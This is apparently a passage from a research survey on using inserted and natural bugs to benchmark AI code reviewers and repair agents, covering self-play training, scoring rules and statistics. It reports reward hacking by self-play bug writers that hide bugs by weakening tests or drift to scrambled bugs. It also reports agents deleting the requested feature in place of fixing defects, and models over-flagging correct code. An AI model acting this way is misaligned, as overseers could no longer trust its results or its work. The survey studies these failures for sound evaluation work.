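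Other training results conflict. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports that SWE-smith's large collection produced a slightly weaker model than SWE-Gym, a much smaller collection of real issues. The SWE-smith paper had reported the reverse when comparing its own results with SWE-Gym's at a training-set size of about 500 repairs. Training outcomes depend on the model, the agent software and the examples chosen, so they are only weak evidence of how realistic a bug is.

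Some of the recorded "bugs" in BugPilot's own examples aren't defects. In one, the agent improved the colour contrast of a display theme. This failed a test that reminds developers to update a stored list when contrast improves. In another, the agent added a category to Faker, a library that generates fake data, and a test failed because it expected the old list of categories. A reviewer who found nothing wrong with the contrast change would be right, but scoring based on the failing test would count this as a miss.

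Another weakness, which Sonwane and colleagues acknowledge, is that the method will produce fewer bugs as models improve, because better models will break fewer tests while adding features. They suggest using a weaker model to write the features, but its mistakes might differ from those of the models that developers use.

### Training a bug writer against a repairer

A fixed prompt for writing bugs keeps producing bugs of the same difficulty while the repair model improves. Some teams have therefore also trained the model that writes the bugs, rewarding it for bugs that suit the repair model's current ability. They call this self-play, after the way game-playing programs improve by playing against themselves.

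In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2026, first released in December 2025), Wei, Sun and colleagues trained a single model to both write and repair bugs. As the bug writer, the model explores a project, works out how to run its tests, and makes a change that causes some of them to fail. It then deletes or weakens tests to hide the bug. As the repairer, it gets the damaged project and the removed tests, and has to make all the tests pass.

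The system also checks that every changed file contributes to the bug. It restores one file at a time and rejects the bug unless each restoration makes at least one failing test pass. This would also help in building review material, because it keeps files unrelated to the failure out of the ground truth.

The bug writer's reward depends on *s*, the share of repair attempts that succeed:

- If the bug fails the checks, the reward is −1.
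- If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, the reward is −0.8.
- Otherwise, the reward is 1 − 1.8*s*.

The bug writer gets a reward of 0.775 for a bug that the repairer fixes once in eight attempts, and 0.1 for one that it fixes four times. If all eight attempts fail, the reward is −0.8. Very hard bugs risk this penalty, so the bug writer does best with bugs that the repairer fixes about a fifth of the time. In practice, a version that rewarded any valid bug regardless of how often it was fixed did almost as well. Wei and colleagues attribute this to noise in the success rate.

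The instructions mattered more. When the researchers just asked for bugs, the model made trivial one-line edits, such as changing `var = 0` to `var = 1`. Telling it to remove large pieces of code produced better training data, and combining those removals with bugs made by undoing historical changes produced the best. The researchers also turned failed repairs into new bugs, because these are accidental mistakes like the ones developers make. The full method raised the model's score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, which has more complex issues.

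Wei and colleagues warn against running self-play for too long. A clever bug writer could make the program fail at random and scramble the rest of the code so that nobody could find the cause. It would control the success rate, and the repairer would learn nothing. A less clever one could stick to one narrow type of bug and get better and better at hiding it. Wei and colleagues recommend grounding the bug writer in large amounts of real code and keeping it close to its original instructions.

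*SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how many self-play bugs were useful for training. A model called the Student tried to repair each bug four times. All four attempts failed in 47 of 63 cases and succeeded in 3. This kind of training compares good attempts with bad ones, so only the remaining 13 cases could be used to train the Student.

To see whether the other bugs were hopeless, the researchers brought in a stronger model, the Teacher, which received no training. It repaired 17 of the 47 bugs at least once in four attempts. Neither model repaired the other 30. The full system therefore rewards the bug writer, called the Injector, only in two situations:

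- The Student fails every time and the Teacher succeeds in at least half of its attempts.
- The Student sometimes succeeds and the Teacher succeeds more often.

Each bug must also make particular tests fail while other chosen tests still pass. The Student's score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 27.7% to 31.7%, compared with 29.1% for the team's own version of Self-Play SWE-RL. If the Teacher repairs a bug, that is good evidence that the bug is fair, meaning a capable model can fix it. The repair doesn't show whether a programmer would ever have made the mistake.

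### Anchored Self-Play and the drift towards strange bugs

In July 2026, Choi, Kaya and colleagues at Stanford studied realism directly in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*. Each of their short Python tasks has a description, tests and a correct solution. One model acts as both bug writer and repairer, as in Self-Play SWE-RL. The bug writer edits the correct solution so that it still runs but fails at least one test, and the repairer gets the description, the faulty program and the test output.

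The repairer tries each bug *K* = 4 times. The fix rate, written ρ, is the number of successful repairs divided by *K*. The bug writer's basic reward is:

- −1 if the bug is invalid, for example because the program doesn't run or passes all the tests
- 1 if 0.25 ≤ ρ ≤ 0.75
- −0.2 if ρ = 0 or ρ = 1
- 0 otherwise

With four attempts, ρ can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so the last case never occurs. Any bug that the repairer fixes one, two or three times out of four earns the full reward. Four attempts give only a rough estimate of difficulty, so a bug that the repairer fixes 10% of the time still has a 34% chance of earning the full reward.

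This reward doesn't depend on whether the bug looks like a mistake that a person or a model would make. Many edits can make a test fail, and few of them resemble natural bugs. As training went on, the repairer kept getting better at fixing the bug writer's bugs. But its fix rate on bugs from other sources rose and then fell, with the largest drop on bugs that people had written or edited. Choi and colleagues conclude that the bug writer had drifted towards bugs that were hard but unrealistic.

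To counter the drift, they gave the system 900 reference bugs to imitate. They used an embedding model, which turns a piece of text or code into a list of numbers so that similar pieces get similar lists. The system embeds the edit that created each new bug and measures its average similarity to the five closest reference edits, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then compares this similarity with *B*, a running average for recent bugs. For a valid bug, the full reward is

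basic reward + λ × clip(similarity − *B*),

where λ is 0.2 and "clip" keeps the difference within a fixed range. If a bug's similarity is 0.6 and the running average is 0.5, the bug gains 0.02. That sounds negligible next to a basic reward of 1. However, the training method compares the four bugs written for the same task with one another, so when all four have earned the same basic reward, similarity alone decides which ones it reinforces.

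The researchers also mixed reference bugs into the repairer's practice. This mixing and the similarity reward each helped only slightly alone, but helped more together. The average fix rate was 29.1% with ordinary self-play, 29.5% with the mixing, 30.9% with the similarity reward and 36.1% with both.

### Four sources of bugs for the same tasks

The fix rates come from BugSourceBench, a benchmark that the same team built. It contains four faulty programs for each task, from four sources, so any difference in fix rates comes from the programs and not from the tasks. For the main results, the researchers used 127 tasks. The table gives the share of bugs that each model repaired when it could see the output of the failing tests:

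| Source of the bug | Untrained small model | Self-play | Anchored Self-Play | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People edited a correct solution to insert a bug | 58.3% | 63.7% | 65.0% | 67.7% |
| People edited a model's failed attempt | 30.8% | 31.5% | 37.0% | 53.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B failed the task | 7.1% | 8.7% | 21.3% | 44.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b failed the task | 7.0% | 12.6% | 21.3% | 50.4% |
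| Average | 25.8% | 29.1% | 36.1% | 54.1% |

Anchoring helped mostly with the models' own mistakes. On bugs that people inserted, it beat ordinary self-play by 1.3 percentage points, or fewer than two of the 127 tasks.

The table doesn't show any harm from drift, since self-play beat the untrained model on every source. The decline appears in the charts of fix rates during training. The researchers used 81 separate tasks to choose which saved version of each model to test, which may explain why the final scores don't show it. Another table in the paper lists a fix rate of 31.7% for ordinary self-play on the bugs people inserted, about half of the 63.7% above. The researchers don't explain the difference, so the size of anchoring's advantage is uncertain. On DebugBench, an outside collection of faulty Python programs, the advantage was small. The anchored model scored 60.3%, compared with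 58.7% for self-play and 55.0% for the untrained model.

Two annotators deliberately inserted the bugs that Choi and colleagues label "Human", following instructions to imitate realistic mistakes with one to four small edits. The failures of Qwen and gpt-oss are natural bugs, because the researchers asked those models to solve the tasks and kept attempts that failed.

The natural bugs were much harder to repair, and the gap grew when the repairer couldn't see the test output. Without it, GPT-5.2 fixed 67.7% of the bugs people had inserted, but only 19.7% of Qwen's mistakes and 17.3% of gpt-oss's. One likely reason is that an annotator's small edit leaves a nearly correct program, while a model that misunderstood the task may have got most of the program wrong. Another is that the task descriptions can be unclear. One task asks for an analysis of "the sum of rows" of a table. The reference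 solution adds up the numbers within each row, but Qwen and gpt-oss added the rows together, which is also a reasonable reading. Without the test output, neither a repairer nor a reviewer can know which reading the tests require.

The kinds of bugs also differed by source. Qwen often misused types and library functions, gpt-oss tended to miss edge cases and constraints, and the edited attempts had more logic errors. Embeddings of bugs from the same source tended to be more similar to each other than to those of bugs from other sources. Results from a review test built from a single source will therefore probably apply mainly to that source.

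Anchoring made the generated bugs more similar to the reference bugs in an embedding comparison, but the reward also uses embeddings to measure similarity. No person judged whether the bugs looked realistic. The reference bugs also came from the same four sources as the test bugs, so "realistic" here means similar to the benchmark.

### Using these bugs to test reviewers

How hard a bug is to repair is a poor guide to how hard it is to detect. Removing a large piece of code gives a repairer a lot to rebuild, but a reviewer would probably notice the gap at once. A flipped comparison is easy to repair when a failing test points to it, but easy to miss in a long pull request. A repairer also knows that the program has a bug, whereas a reviewer has to decide whether there is one and can raise false alarms on correct code.

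A failing test is good evidence that a bug is real if someone checks that the test describes behaviour people want. The contrast test in BugPilot would not pass that check. A failing test also doesn't show that a bug is realistic. *SWE-Hub* (2026) reports that trivial changes, such as a flipped comparison, pass filters based on failing tests, and it describes a separate agent built to write bugs that involve several parts of a project.

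When a program contains several inserted changes, each one needs to be tested separately. *BuggyMLE* (2026), a benchmark of broken machine-learning code, measured the effect of each change on its own and found that some had no effect and some improved the result. Like equivalent mutants, such changes would distort a reviewer's recall. SWE-smith avoids this by combining only bugs that each broke a test on their own.

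One way to judge whether generated bugs are realistic is to compare them with natural bugs. *RXSynth* (2026), which concerns crashes in Java programs, cites research in which a smaller set of generated bugs, chosen for their similarity to real ones, was better training material than a larger unfiltered set. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes a system that learns bug patterns from historical fixes and applies them to new code, and reports that its tasks are more realistic and diverse than those from earlier methods. Because the patterns come from past fixes, they reflect mistakes people actually made, but only those that someone found.

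The other source is the way the bug arose. If the aim is to test reviewers on model-written code, the obvious material is code that a model wrote while trying to do a good job. BugPilot's approach would need a few changes for this purpose:

1. Hide some of the project's tests, and let the agent see and run the rest.
2. Ask the agent for a feature and a description of its change, as it would write for a pull request.
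3. Keep the change as a test case if it passes the visible tests and fails a hidden one.
4. Have a person read the failing test, decide whether the behaviour is a defect, and mark the lines responsible. The failure alone doesn't show which of 400 new lines is wrong.
5. Use changes that pass every test as controls for counting false alarms, bearing in mind that they may contain bugs that no test covers.

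The fourth step takes most of the work. When a model is asked to insert a bug, its edit is the ground truth, but an accidental bug has to be located after the code is written.

The description in the second step matters because reviewers read it. Yang and colleagues tested AI reviewers on natural bugs from real pull requests and found cases where a reviewer trusted a misleading description. An agent that believes its buggy code is correct will describe it wrongly but sincerely, while someone who inserts a bug has to write a false description on purpose. The AI reviewers they tested also caught fewer bugs in larger and more varied pull requests, so a three-line change may be an easier test than a whole feature.

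An experimenter could also train a bug writer against a reviewer, rewarding the writer for each bug the reviewer misses. The self-play results suggest this would go wrong in much the same way. The bug writer could earn its reward with scrambled code or changes that people disagree about, and the reviewer's recall would fall for reasons that have little to do with ordinary mistakes. OpenAI's contractors applied a mild version of the same pressure when they replaced bugs that an AI critic always caught, but a person still wrote each bug. Favoring bugs similar to reference bugs could limit the drift, and Choi and colleagues saw gains with as few as 50 reference bugs. But the reference bugs would have to be natural, so the experimenter would still need to collect some.

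## How is a review scored against known bugs?

A scorer can check a repair by rerunning the failing test, but a review is free text, so the scorer has to read each comment and decide whether it names the known bug. The scorer also has to decide how to count the other comments, some of which may be correct too. These two decisions can change a reviewer's score by more than the gap between two competing reviewers.

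### Deciding whether a comment names the bug

The function `total_of_last` from the first section has an off-by-one error on the line that starts its loop. Reviewers might leave any of these comments:

| Comment | On the faulty line? | Names the bug? |
|---|---|---|
| "The loop ends one item early, so it never adds the newest price." | Yes | Yes |
| "Please double-check the loop bounds." | Yes | Arguably |
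| "`i` is a poor variable name." | Yes | No |
| "For 3, 5 and 7 with *n* = 2, this returns 5 instead of 12." | No, on the last line | Yes, by its effect |

A scorer that compares only line numbers would accept the first three comments and reject the fourth. Qodo, which sells an AI reviewer, describes a stricter rule in *How we built a real-world benchmark for AI code review*. A comment counts as a hit only if it describes the problem accurately and gives the right file and line. This rule rejects the complaint about the variable name, but also the last comment, which most programmers would find helpful.

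Some bugs involve more than one line. In one pull request in *Fixed or Deleted?*, a parameter of a shared function became required, but four existing calls left it out. A comment about one of those calls could count as a full hit or a quarter of one, and the scorer has to choose in advance. *Fixed or Deleted?* accepted a repair only if it dealt with all four calls.

Older benchmarks measured how much a comment's wording overlapped with a reference comment, not whether it identified the same bug. *SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach by showing three experts 1,000 pairs of reviews and asking which review in each pair was better. BLEU, a common measure of word overlap, agreed with the experts less often than chance would predict. Two comments can describe the same bug in entirely different words, or different bugs in mostly the same words.

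People can instead judge whether a review caught the bug. OpenAI's contractors rated on a scale from 1 to 7 whether a critique had pointed out the inserted bug. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), a study of changes to the instruction files that AI agents read, used a yes-or-no judgment. Two people judged each AI review separately, and to count a match, each had to quote the words in the review that raised the same concern.

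Human judges are slow and expensive, so most recent benchmarks use a language model as the judge. Zeng and colleagues spent about $1.57 on computation to judge a full run of 1,000 pull requests. Researchers check such a judge by comparing its decisions with people's, usually with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two raters each reject 80% of the comments. They would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of them by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.69.

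Language models do well when they only have to decide whether a comment matches a known bug. Yang and colleagues used three models from different companies and took their majority vote, because a judge may favour reviews by models from its own family. On 40 reviews that the researchers also judged by hand, kappa was 0.89. Zeng and colleagues compared three people and several model judges on 100 reviews, and every pair had a kappa between 0.71 and 0.87. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a study of security flaws, the judge agreed with two security researchers on 48 of 50 findings.

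Agreement is lower when the judge also has to say whether the other comments are any good. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) used a model to sort comments into those that matched a human reviewer's comment, those that were plausible but unmatched, and those that were fabricated. A blind relabelling of 30 comments gave a kappa of 0.75, and a second model's labels for 127 comments gave 0.62 against the first model's. Pereira and colleagues asked three expert developers to sort 60 comments into hits, other valid suggestions and noise. Pairs of experts agreed on between 48% and 75% of the comments, which limits how closely a judge can be expected to match them. The model judge matched the experts' majority on 71.7%.

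The judges' mistakes mostly make recall look lower than it is. In the security study, both disputed findings were real matches that the judge had rejected, and the researchers found only one false match among all those it had accepted. The judge that Pereira and colleagues checked against people mostly erred by labelling a hit as just a valid suggestion.

Measured recall also depends on the judge. Pereira and colleagues gave the same comments, written by GPT-5-mini, to three judges. The share of reviews judged to have caught the known bug was 28.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, 35.6% with DeepSeek V4 Flash and 37.4% with GPT-5.4. With all three judges, GPT-5-mini scored higher when it first criticised and revised its own review. Two recall figures are therefore comparable only if the same judge, with the same instructions, produced both.

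Another way to score a review is to test whether it leads to a repair, which skips the matching step. Yang and colleagues describe c-CRAB, a benchmark in which a coding agent receives the review and must write code that passes a test. If the agent succeeds, the review presumably contained enough information, but the agent may find the bug on its own, or fail to fix a bug that the review described perfectly.

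*Fixed or Deleted?* asked agents to review pull requests and repair whatever was wrong. Its largest model, Claude Fable 5.1, working alone, removed the inserted defects in 80% of runs, but in 44 of the 125 runs it did this by deleting the new feature that the pull request was meant to add. It actually repaired the defects in only 45% of runs.

### Comments that match nothing

Suppose a reviewer leaves ten comments on a pull request with one inserted bug. One comment identifies the bug, six make other valid points and three are wrong. The reviewer's recall is 1 out of 1. Its precision is 10% if the scorer counts every unmatched comment as a false alarm, and 70% if the scorer accepts the valid ones. Someone has to check the other nine comments to get the second figure, because the ground truth covers only the inserted bug.

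This makes precision harder to measure than recall. For recall, the scorer needs to know about one bug and look for it. For precision, the scorer has to know whether anything a reviewer might say about the code is true. Researchers deal with this in several ways:

- **Count every unmatched comment as a false alarm.** *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) describes a test with 150 inserted errors in 30 pieces of work. A reviewer who correctly reported an error that was already there lost precision for it.
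- **Leave precision out.** *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) takes this route, on the grounds that treating unmatched comments as false would give a misleading estimate. Its results therefore don't show how noisy the reviewers were.
- **Add a middle category.** Kumar doesn't count plausible comments as fabrications, although a review with too many of them loses points. Pereira and colleagues report a usefulness rate, the share of comments that either name the known bug or make another valid point. It is 70% in the example above.
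- **Complete the ground truth first.** Qodo checked each pull request after inserting its bugs and added any natural flaws it found to the record.

None of these gives a certain answer. The middle category relies on the judge's decision, and judges differ far more about usefulness than about known bugs. The three judges used by Pereira and colleagues put the usefulness rate at 41.7%, 78.5% and 97.5% for the same set of GPT-5-mini comments. Completing the ground truth helps only with flaws that the checkers can find.

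A practical compromise is to have people judge a random sample of the unmatched comments. If a reviewer leaves 400 unmatched comments and 15 of a random 50 are correct, about 120 of the 400 are probably real findings. The people judging shouldn't know which reviewer wrote each comment.

### Flagging everything

A reviewer who flags every line may catch more bugs but loses precision. Suppose a test has ten pull requests, each with 50 changed lines and one inserted bug. A careful reviewer leaves 12 comments and names 6 of the bugs, for a precision of 50%. Another reviewer comments on all 500 changed lines and names 9, for a precision of 1.8%.

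| | Comments | Bugs named | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 12 | 6 | 60% | 50% |
| Comments on every line | 500 | 9 | 90% | 1.8% |

A ranking by recall alone would put the second reviewer first.

More comments don't always raise recall much. Zeng and colleagues tested several reviewing tools with the same model, DeepSeek-R1. One tool, which also gave the model warnings from static analysis, left 7.95 comments per pull request on average and found 28.4% of the known problems, with 3.3% precision. Another left 1.66 comments and found 25.5%, with 14.6% precision. These figures come from 2025 models, and the strict scoring counts any valid but unrecorded finding as a false alarm.

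One remedy is to limit how many comments count. Yang and colleagues had each reviewer rank its findings by severity, then scored only the first few. Claude Opus 5 named 48.3% of the bugs that people had caught before merging in its first comment, 71.2% in its first three and 86.0% in its first ten. Under this rule, flagging everything doesn't help a reviewer unless it can also tell which comments matter most. The rule doesn't measure false alarms, though, so a reviewer with one correct comment and four wrong ones gets the same credit as a reviewer with a single correct comment.

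Pushing a reviewer to search harder may not always produce more worthless comments. An early version of *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reported that an agent told to look for bugs it had missed also made more of them. A later version tested four models with three judges, and both the detection rate and the average usefulness rate rose for every model when it was pushed to search harder. The later evidence is stronger, but the judges disagreed about usefulness, so the rise in usefulness is less certain than the rise in detection.

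### Why a test needs clean code

If every pull request in a test contains a bug, a reviewer can score well by assuming that every change is faulty. For example, suppose the reviewer only has to say whether a change is faulty. With ten faulty changes, a reviewer that always answers "yes" is right every time and raises no false alarms. Adding ten correct changes leaves its recall at 100% but lowers its precision to 50%, because it now raises ten false alarms.

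Some models behave a little like this reviewer. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) gave models short programs and asked whether each one met its specification. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, rejected 26% to 36% of the correct programs, depending on the set, and 45% to 74% when the prompt also asked for an explanation. With that longer prompt, it accepted no faulty programs on two of the three sets, so it would have scored perfectly on them if they had contained no correct programs.

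Agents that can edit code also change code that is already correct. *Fixed or Deleted?* included five correct pull requests and asked each model, working alone, to review them and fix any problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 edited the code in 64% of its runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 edited it in every run, and Fable 5.1 either edited it or deleted the feature in every run. The researcher suggests that the models took the instruction to fix problems as a sign that problems existed. A reviewer in a test probably makes the same inference if its instructions mention bugs, which is a good reason to use the ordinary prompt.

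Precision also depends on the share of clean code in the test. Suppose a reviewer flags 80% of faulty changes and 20% of correct ones. In a test with 100 of each, it flags 80 faulty changes and 20 correct ones, so its precision is 80%. At a company where only 50 of every 1,000 changes are faulty, the same reviewer flags 40 of those and 190 of the 950 correct ones, so its precision is 17%. It is better to report the false-alarm rate on clean code separately, so that others can work out the precision for their own mix.

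It is hard to confirm that code has no bugs. Zeng and colleagues built a set of 500 pull requests that needed changes and 500 that didn't. For the clean half, they picked pull requests in which human reviewers had asked for no changes, removed any that had introduced problems fixed later, and had people check the rest. They matched the two halves by size so that a model couldn't tell them apart by counting lines. The test counts any comment on a clean pull request as a false alarm, even if it describes a natural bug that nobody has noticed.

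Inserted bugs offer a cleaner control because the experimenter still has the code from before the insertion. The experimenter can use the two versions to measure missed bugs and false alarms on nearly identical code. If reviewers make the same complaint about both versions, it isn't about the inserted bug but may point to a natural bug in the original, so a person can check just those complaints. No reviewer should see both versions, since comparing them would reveal the inserted bug.

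### What different benchmarks count as the truth

Benchmarks for reviewing pull requests differ in where their known flaws come from:

| Benchmark | Source of the known flaws | Size | Clean pull requests | Unmatched comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qodo | Mostly a language model that inserted them | 580 flaws in 100 pull requests | None | False alarms |
| CR-Bench-v2 (Pereira and colleagues) | Natural bugs traced from later fixes | 174 verified pull requests, one bug each | None | Useful or noise |
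| SWE-PRBench (Kumar) | Human reviewers' comments | 350 pull requests, 100 of them tested | None | Plausible or fabricated |
| SWR-Bench (Zeng and colleagues) | Changes that came out of human review | 1,000 pull requests | 500 | False alarms |
| *Fixed or Deleted?* | A researcher who inserted them | 31 flaws in 25 pull requests | 5 | None, because it scores repairs |

Qodo started with merged pull requests that had needed no immediate fixes. A language model edited each one to break the project's coding rules without changing what the code did, then inserted one to three functional bugs. So at most 300 of the 580 flaws are inserted functional bugs, and a reviewer's overall score depends heavily on whether it checks coding rules. Qodo's product came first, which is a reason to use the benchmark for its method rather than its rankings.

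*Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins* (Jai, 2026), written for the competing vendor DeepSource, found that pattern across the industry. Greptile reported that its reviewer caught 82% of the bugs in 50 pull requests. When another vendor, Augment Code, later ran a test on the same five projects, Greptile's product scored 45%. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. One likely cause is that Augment changed the ground truth. Qodo's *AI Code Review Benchmarks* explains that Greptile's test had one known bug per pull request and ignored unrelated false alarms. Augment added other valid findings to the ground truth, which gave reviewers more to miss, and also measured precision. The product may also have changed between the two tests.

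Human comments describe naturally occurring issues, but unlike a list of inserted bugs, they are incomplete. The eight models in Kumar's study found between 21% and 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised, according to the results table, although the abstract gives 15% as the lower end. Yang and colleagues argue that such scores are hard to interpret, because human reviewers leave trivial comments and miss real problems. False comments seem to be a smaller problem than valid points the reviewers never made, since only 25 of the 1,987 substantive human comments in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* turned out to be false.

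Using confirmed bugs, as Pereira and colleagues did, avoids the trivial comments. Their best systems detected about a third of the bugs, far below the 71.9% that the best reviewer in Yang and colleagues' study reached within five comments. At least part of the gap comes from the models. Pereira and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and weaker models, none of which could run code or use tools, whereas Yang and colleagues gave newer models the whole repository to explore. In that study, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47.7% in February 2026 and Claude Opus 5 scored 71.9% in July, on the same tasks. The two benchmarks also contain different bugs, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the models.

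The types of flaw in the record can affect a score as much as the reviewer's ability. Most of the defects in *Fixed or Deleted?* broke a project rule that the code doesn't reveal, such as which parts of the program may depend on which. Models working alone repaired the defect in 14 or 15 of 15 runs when it was visible in the code, but in only 5 to 19 of 45 when it broke an architectural rule. An average over both types would describe neither well and would change with the mix of defects. The study also found that a commercial checker greatly increased the repair rate, but the researcher's company makes that checker, so the researcher had an interest in the result.

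### How certain is a recall score?

A reviewer that finds 17 of 20 inserted bugs has a measured recall of 85%, but with a different 20 bugs of the same kind it might have found 14 or 19. The exact 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true recalls that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 62% to 97%. If the true recall were 62%, the reviewer would find 17 or more of the 20 bugs only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 97%, it would find 17 or fewer only about 2.5% of the time.

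Finding 85 of 100 inserted bugs gives an interval of roughly 76% to 91%. Inserting more bugs narrows the interval, but halving its width takes about four times as many.

An experimenter can compare two reviewers on different bugs or on the same ones. With different bugs, one reviewer may get an easier set. With the same bugs, those that both find or both miss don't help show which reviewer is better, so McNemar's test uses only the bugs that exactly one reviewer finds. The test calculates how often the split would be at least as uneven if a fair coin decided which reviewer found each of these bugs.

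For example, Reviewer C finds 17 of 20 bugs and Reviewer D finds 11. The result depends on how their findings overlap:

| Found by both | Only C | Only D | Neither | McNemar's test (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 6 | 0 | 3 | *p* = 0.03 |
| 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 | *p* = 0.07 |
| 8 | 9 | 3 | 0 | *p* = 0.15 |

The *p* value is the chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, if the two reviewers were equally good. In the first row it is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 0.03, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. In the other rows it is above 0.05, although the totals are the same. Readers therefore can't run the test from published recall figures alone, because they need to know which bugs each reviewer found.

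The number of bugs needed to tell two reviewers apart depends mostly on the size of the difference between them. The estimates below are for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 0.05 significance threshold. The last column assumes that the weaker reviewer finds some bugs that the stronger one misses, and that these make up 5% of all the bugs.

| True recalls | Bugs per reviewer, different bugs | Bugs in total, same bugs for both |
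|---|---|---|
| 80% and 50% | 39 | 33 |
| 80% and 70% | 294 | 155 |
| 80% and 75% | 1,094 | 469 |

A set of 20 or 30 bugs can therefore distinguish a good reviewer from a poor one, but not two good reviewers from each other. Testing both reviewers on the same bugs helps because both tend to miss the hard ones. If the reviewers' misses were unrelated, distinguishing detection rates of 80% and 70% would still take nearly 300 shared bugs. Pereira and colleagues compared their systems on the same 174 pull requests. Letting GPT-5.2 revise its own review raised its detection rate by 2.9 to 5.7 percentage points, depending on the judge, but none of the gains was statistically significant.

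Running a reviewer several times on the same bugs doesn't replace collecting more bugs. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, ran versions of an AI review system three times on each of eight cases with inserted defects. One version found the defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14 of 24. Treating the runs as independent gives *p* = 0.017, which looks like a clear improvement. But the three runs on a case usually had the same outcome, so the test effectively had eight observations. The better version was ahead in five cases and level in the other three, which gives *p* = 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625. Kwon concluded that the study needed 12 to 25 cases instead of more repeats.

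The same correction changes a result in *Fixed or Deleted?*, which ran each of its 25 faulty pull requests five times. The researcher compared how often the defect was gone after using the small model with the checker and after using the largest model alone. McNemar's test gives *p* = 0.029 on the individual runs, but a test that treats each pull request as one observation gives *p* = 0.27. Bugs that share a pull request need the same correction, because a reviewer who misreads the change may miss all of them. Qodo's 580 flaws come from 100 pull requests, so an interval that treated them as 580 independent observations would be too narrow.

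Repeated runs are still useful because they show how much a reviewer's results vary by chance. Two of Kwon's versions began with the same prompt, but after that first stage one had found the defect in 15 of 24 runs and the other in 20. Kwon didn't check that the model version and settings were the same, so something other than chance may have contributed. A single run of each version could have made either one look better.

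## Are inserted bugs as hard to find as natural ones?

If reviewers catch inserted bugs more easily than natural ones, a recall score based on inserted bugs will overstate what they catch in everyday work, even if the test uses thousands of bugs and the score is statistically precise. Error seeding assumed from the start that inserted and natural bugs were alike. But inserted bugs can look like natural ones without being equally hard to find.

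### Bugs that behave alike can look different

Researchers usually judge likeness by behaviour. *Vulnerability Mimicking Mutants* (2023), for example, counts a mutant as an imitation of a vulnerability only if exactly the same tests fail on both, which gives an Ochiai coefficient of 1. This definition ignores how the code reads. Here are two ways of putting the off-by-one error into `total_of_last`, the function from the first section:

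```python
# Version 1
for i in range(len(prices) - n, len(prices) - 1):
    total += prices[i]

# Version 2
for i in range(len(prices) - n, len(prices)):
    if i == len(prices) - 1:
        break
    total += prices[i]
```

Both versions leave out the newest price and return the same result for every input, so no test can distinguish them. But a reader could easily miss the bug in the first, while the second has two extra lines whose only effect is to skip the last price.

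Many inserted bugs don't behave like natural ones. *IBIR* (2020) describes a system that reads a written bug report and tries to insert a similar bug. With 100 attempts per natural bug, its best imitation had an Ochiai coefficient (a measure of similarity) above 0.5 for more than half of the natural bugs. That was better than ordinary mutation testing, but many of the inserted bugs still had little in common with their targets. In *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024), existing mutation operators could fully reproduce only 20% of the natural bugs in collections from machine-learning programs, or 43% without two collections that the mutation tool was not designed for.

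People can also judge how bugs look. *SWE-at-Scale* reports human preference scores for several kinds of generated bug. Bugs that a model wrote on request scored much lower than bugs that arose when a model tried to reimplement existing code.

None of these comparisons measures difficulty, because a realistic bug can be obvious and a contrived one very hard to find. The only direct test is to give the same tools or reviewers both inserted and natural bugs.

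### What fuzzers found and what they missed

Some of the earliest careful comparisons concern fuzzers, because LAVA had supplied many inserted bugs to test them on. *An Empirical Study on Benchmarks of Artificial Software Vulnerabilities* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2020) compared 2,669 artificial bugs with 80 natural vulnerabilities from 40 products. The artificial bugs came from LAVA-M, from Rode0day (a bug-finding contest that mostly used LAVA) and from DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, for which security experts wrote small faulty programs by hand. The study recorded which comparisons in the code an input had to satisfy to reach each bug, and whether the program transformed the input along the way, for example by converting text to a number.

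| | LAVA-M | Rode0day | Cyber Grand Challenge | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs studied | 587 | 1,963 | 119 | 80 |
| Comparisons with a 32-bit integer | 92% | 87% | 21.5% | 17% |
| Comparisons with a single character | 8% | 10% | 40% | 51% |
| Inputs transformed on the way | 0% | 8% | 40% | 61.8% |

The hand-written bugs were much closer to the natural ones than the automatically inserted ones were. Triggering a natural vulnerability also tended to take more than an input that reaches the faulty line. For example, one program copies text into a buffer with room for 128 characters, which causes a problem only if the text is longer. A LAVA-M bug, by contrast, crashes the program as soon as the magic value matches.

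Geng and colleagues then made the bugs in one LAVA-M program more realistic and ran AFL, a widely used fuzzer, on each version for five hours, repeating each run five times. Giving the comparisons a realistic mix of types made the bugs much easier to find, because some comparisons then involved only a single character, which a fuzzer can guess quickly. When transformations were added instead, AFL found nothing, but it had found so little in the original that the difference was not significant. With both changes together, AFL found significantly more crashes than in the original, so the more realistic bugs were easier for it to find in this program.

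In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2021), Bundt, Fasano and colleagues ran a far larger experiment and came to the opposite conclusion. They tested eight fuzzers on 20 programs with inserted bugs, 16 from Rode0day and four from LAVA-M. The runs lasted one to 28 days and used about 733,000 hours of processor time in total.

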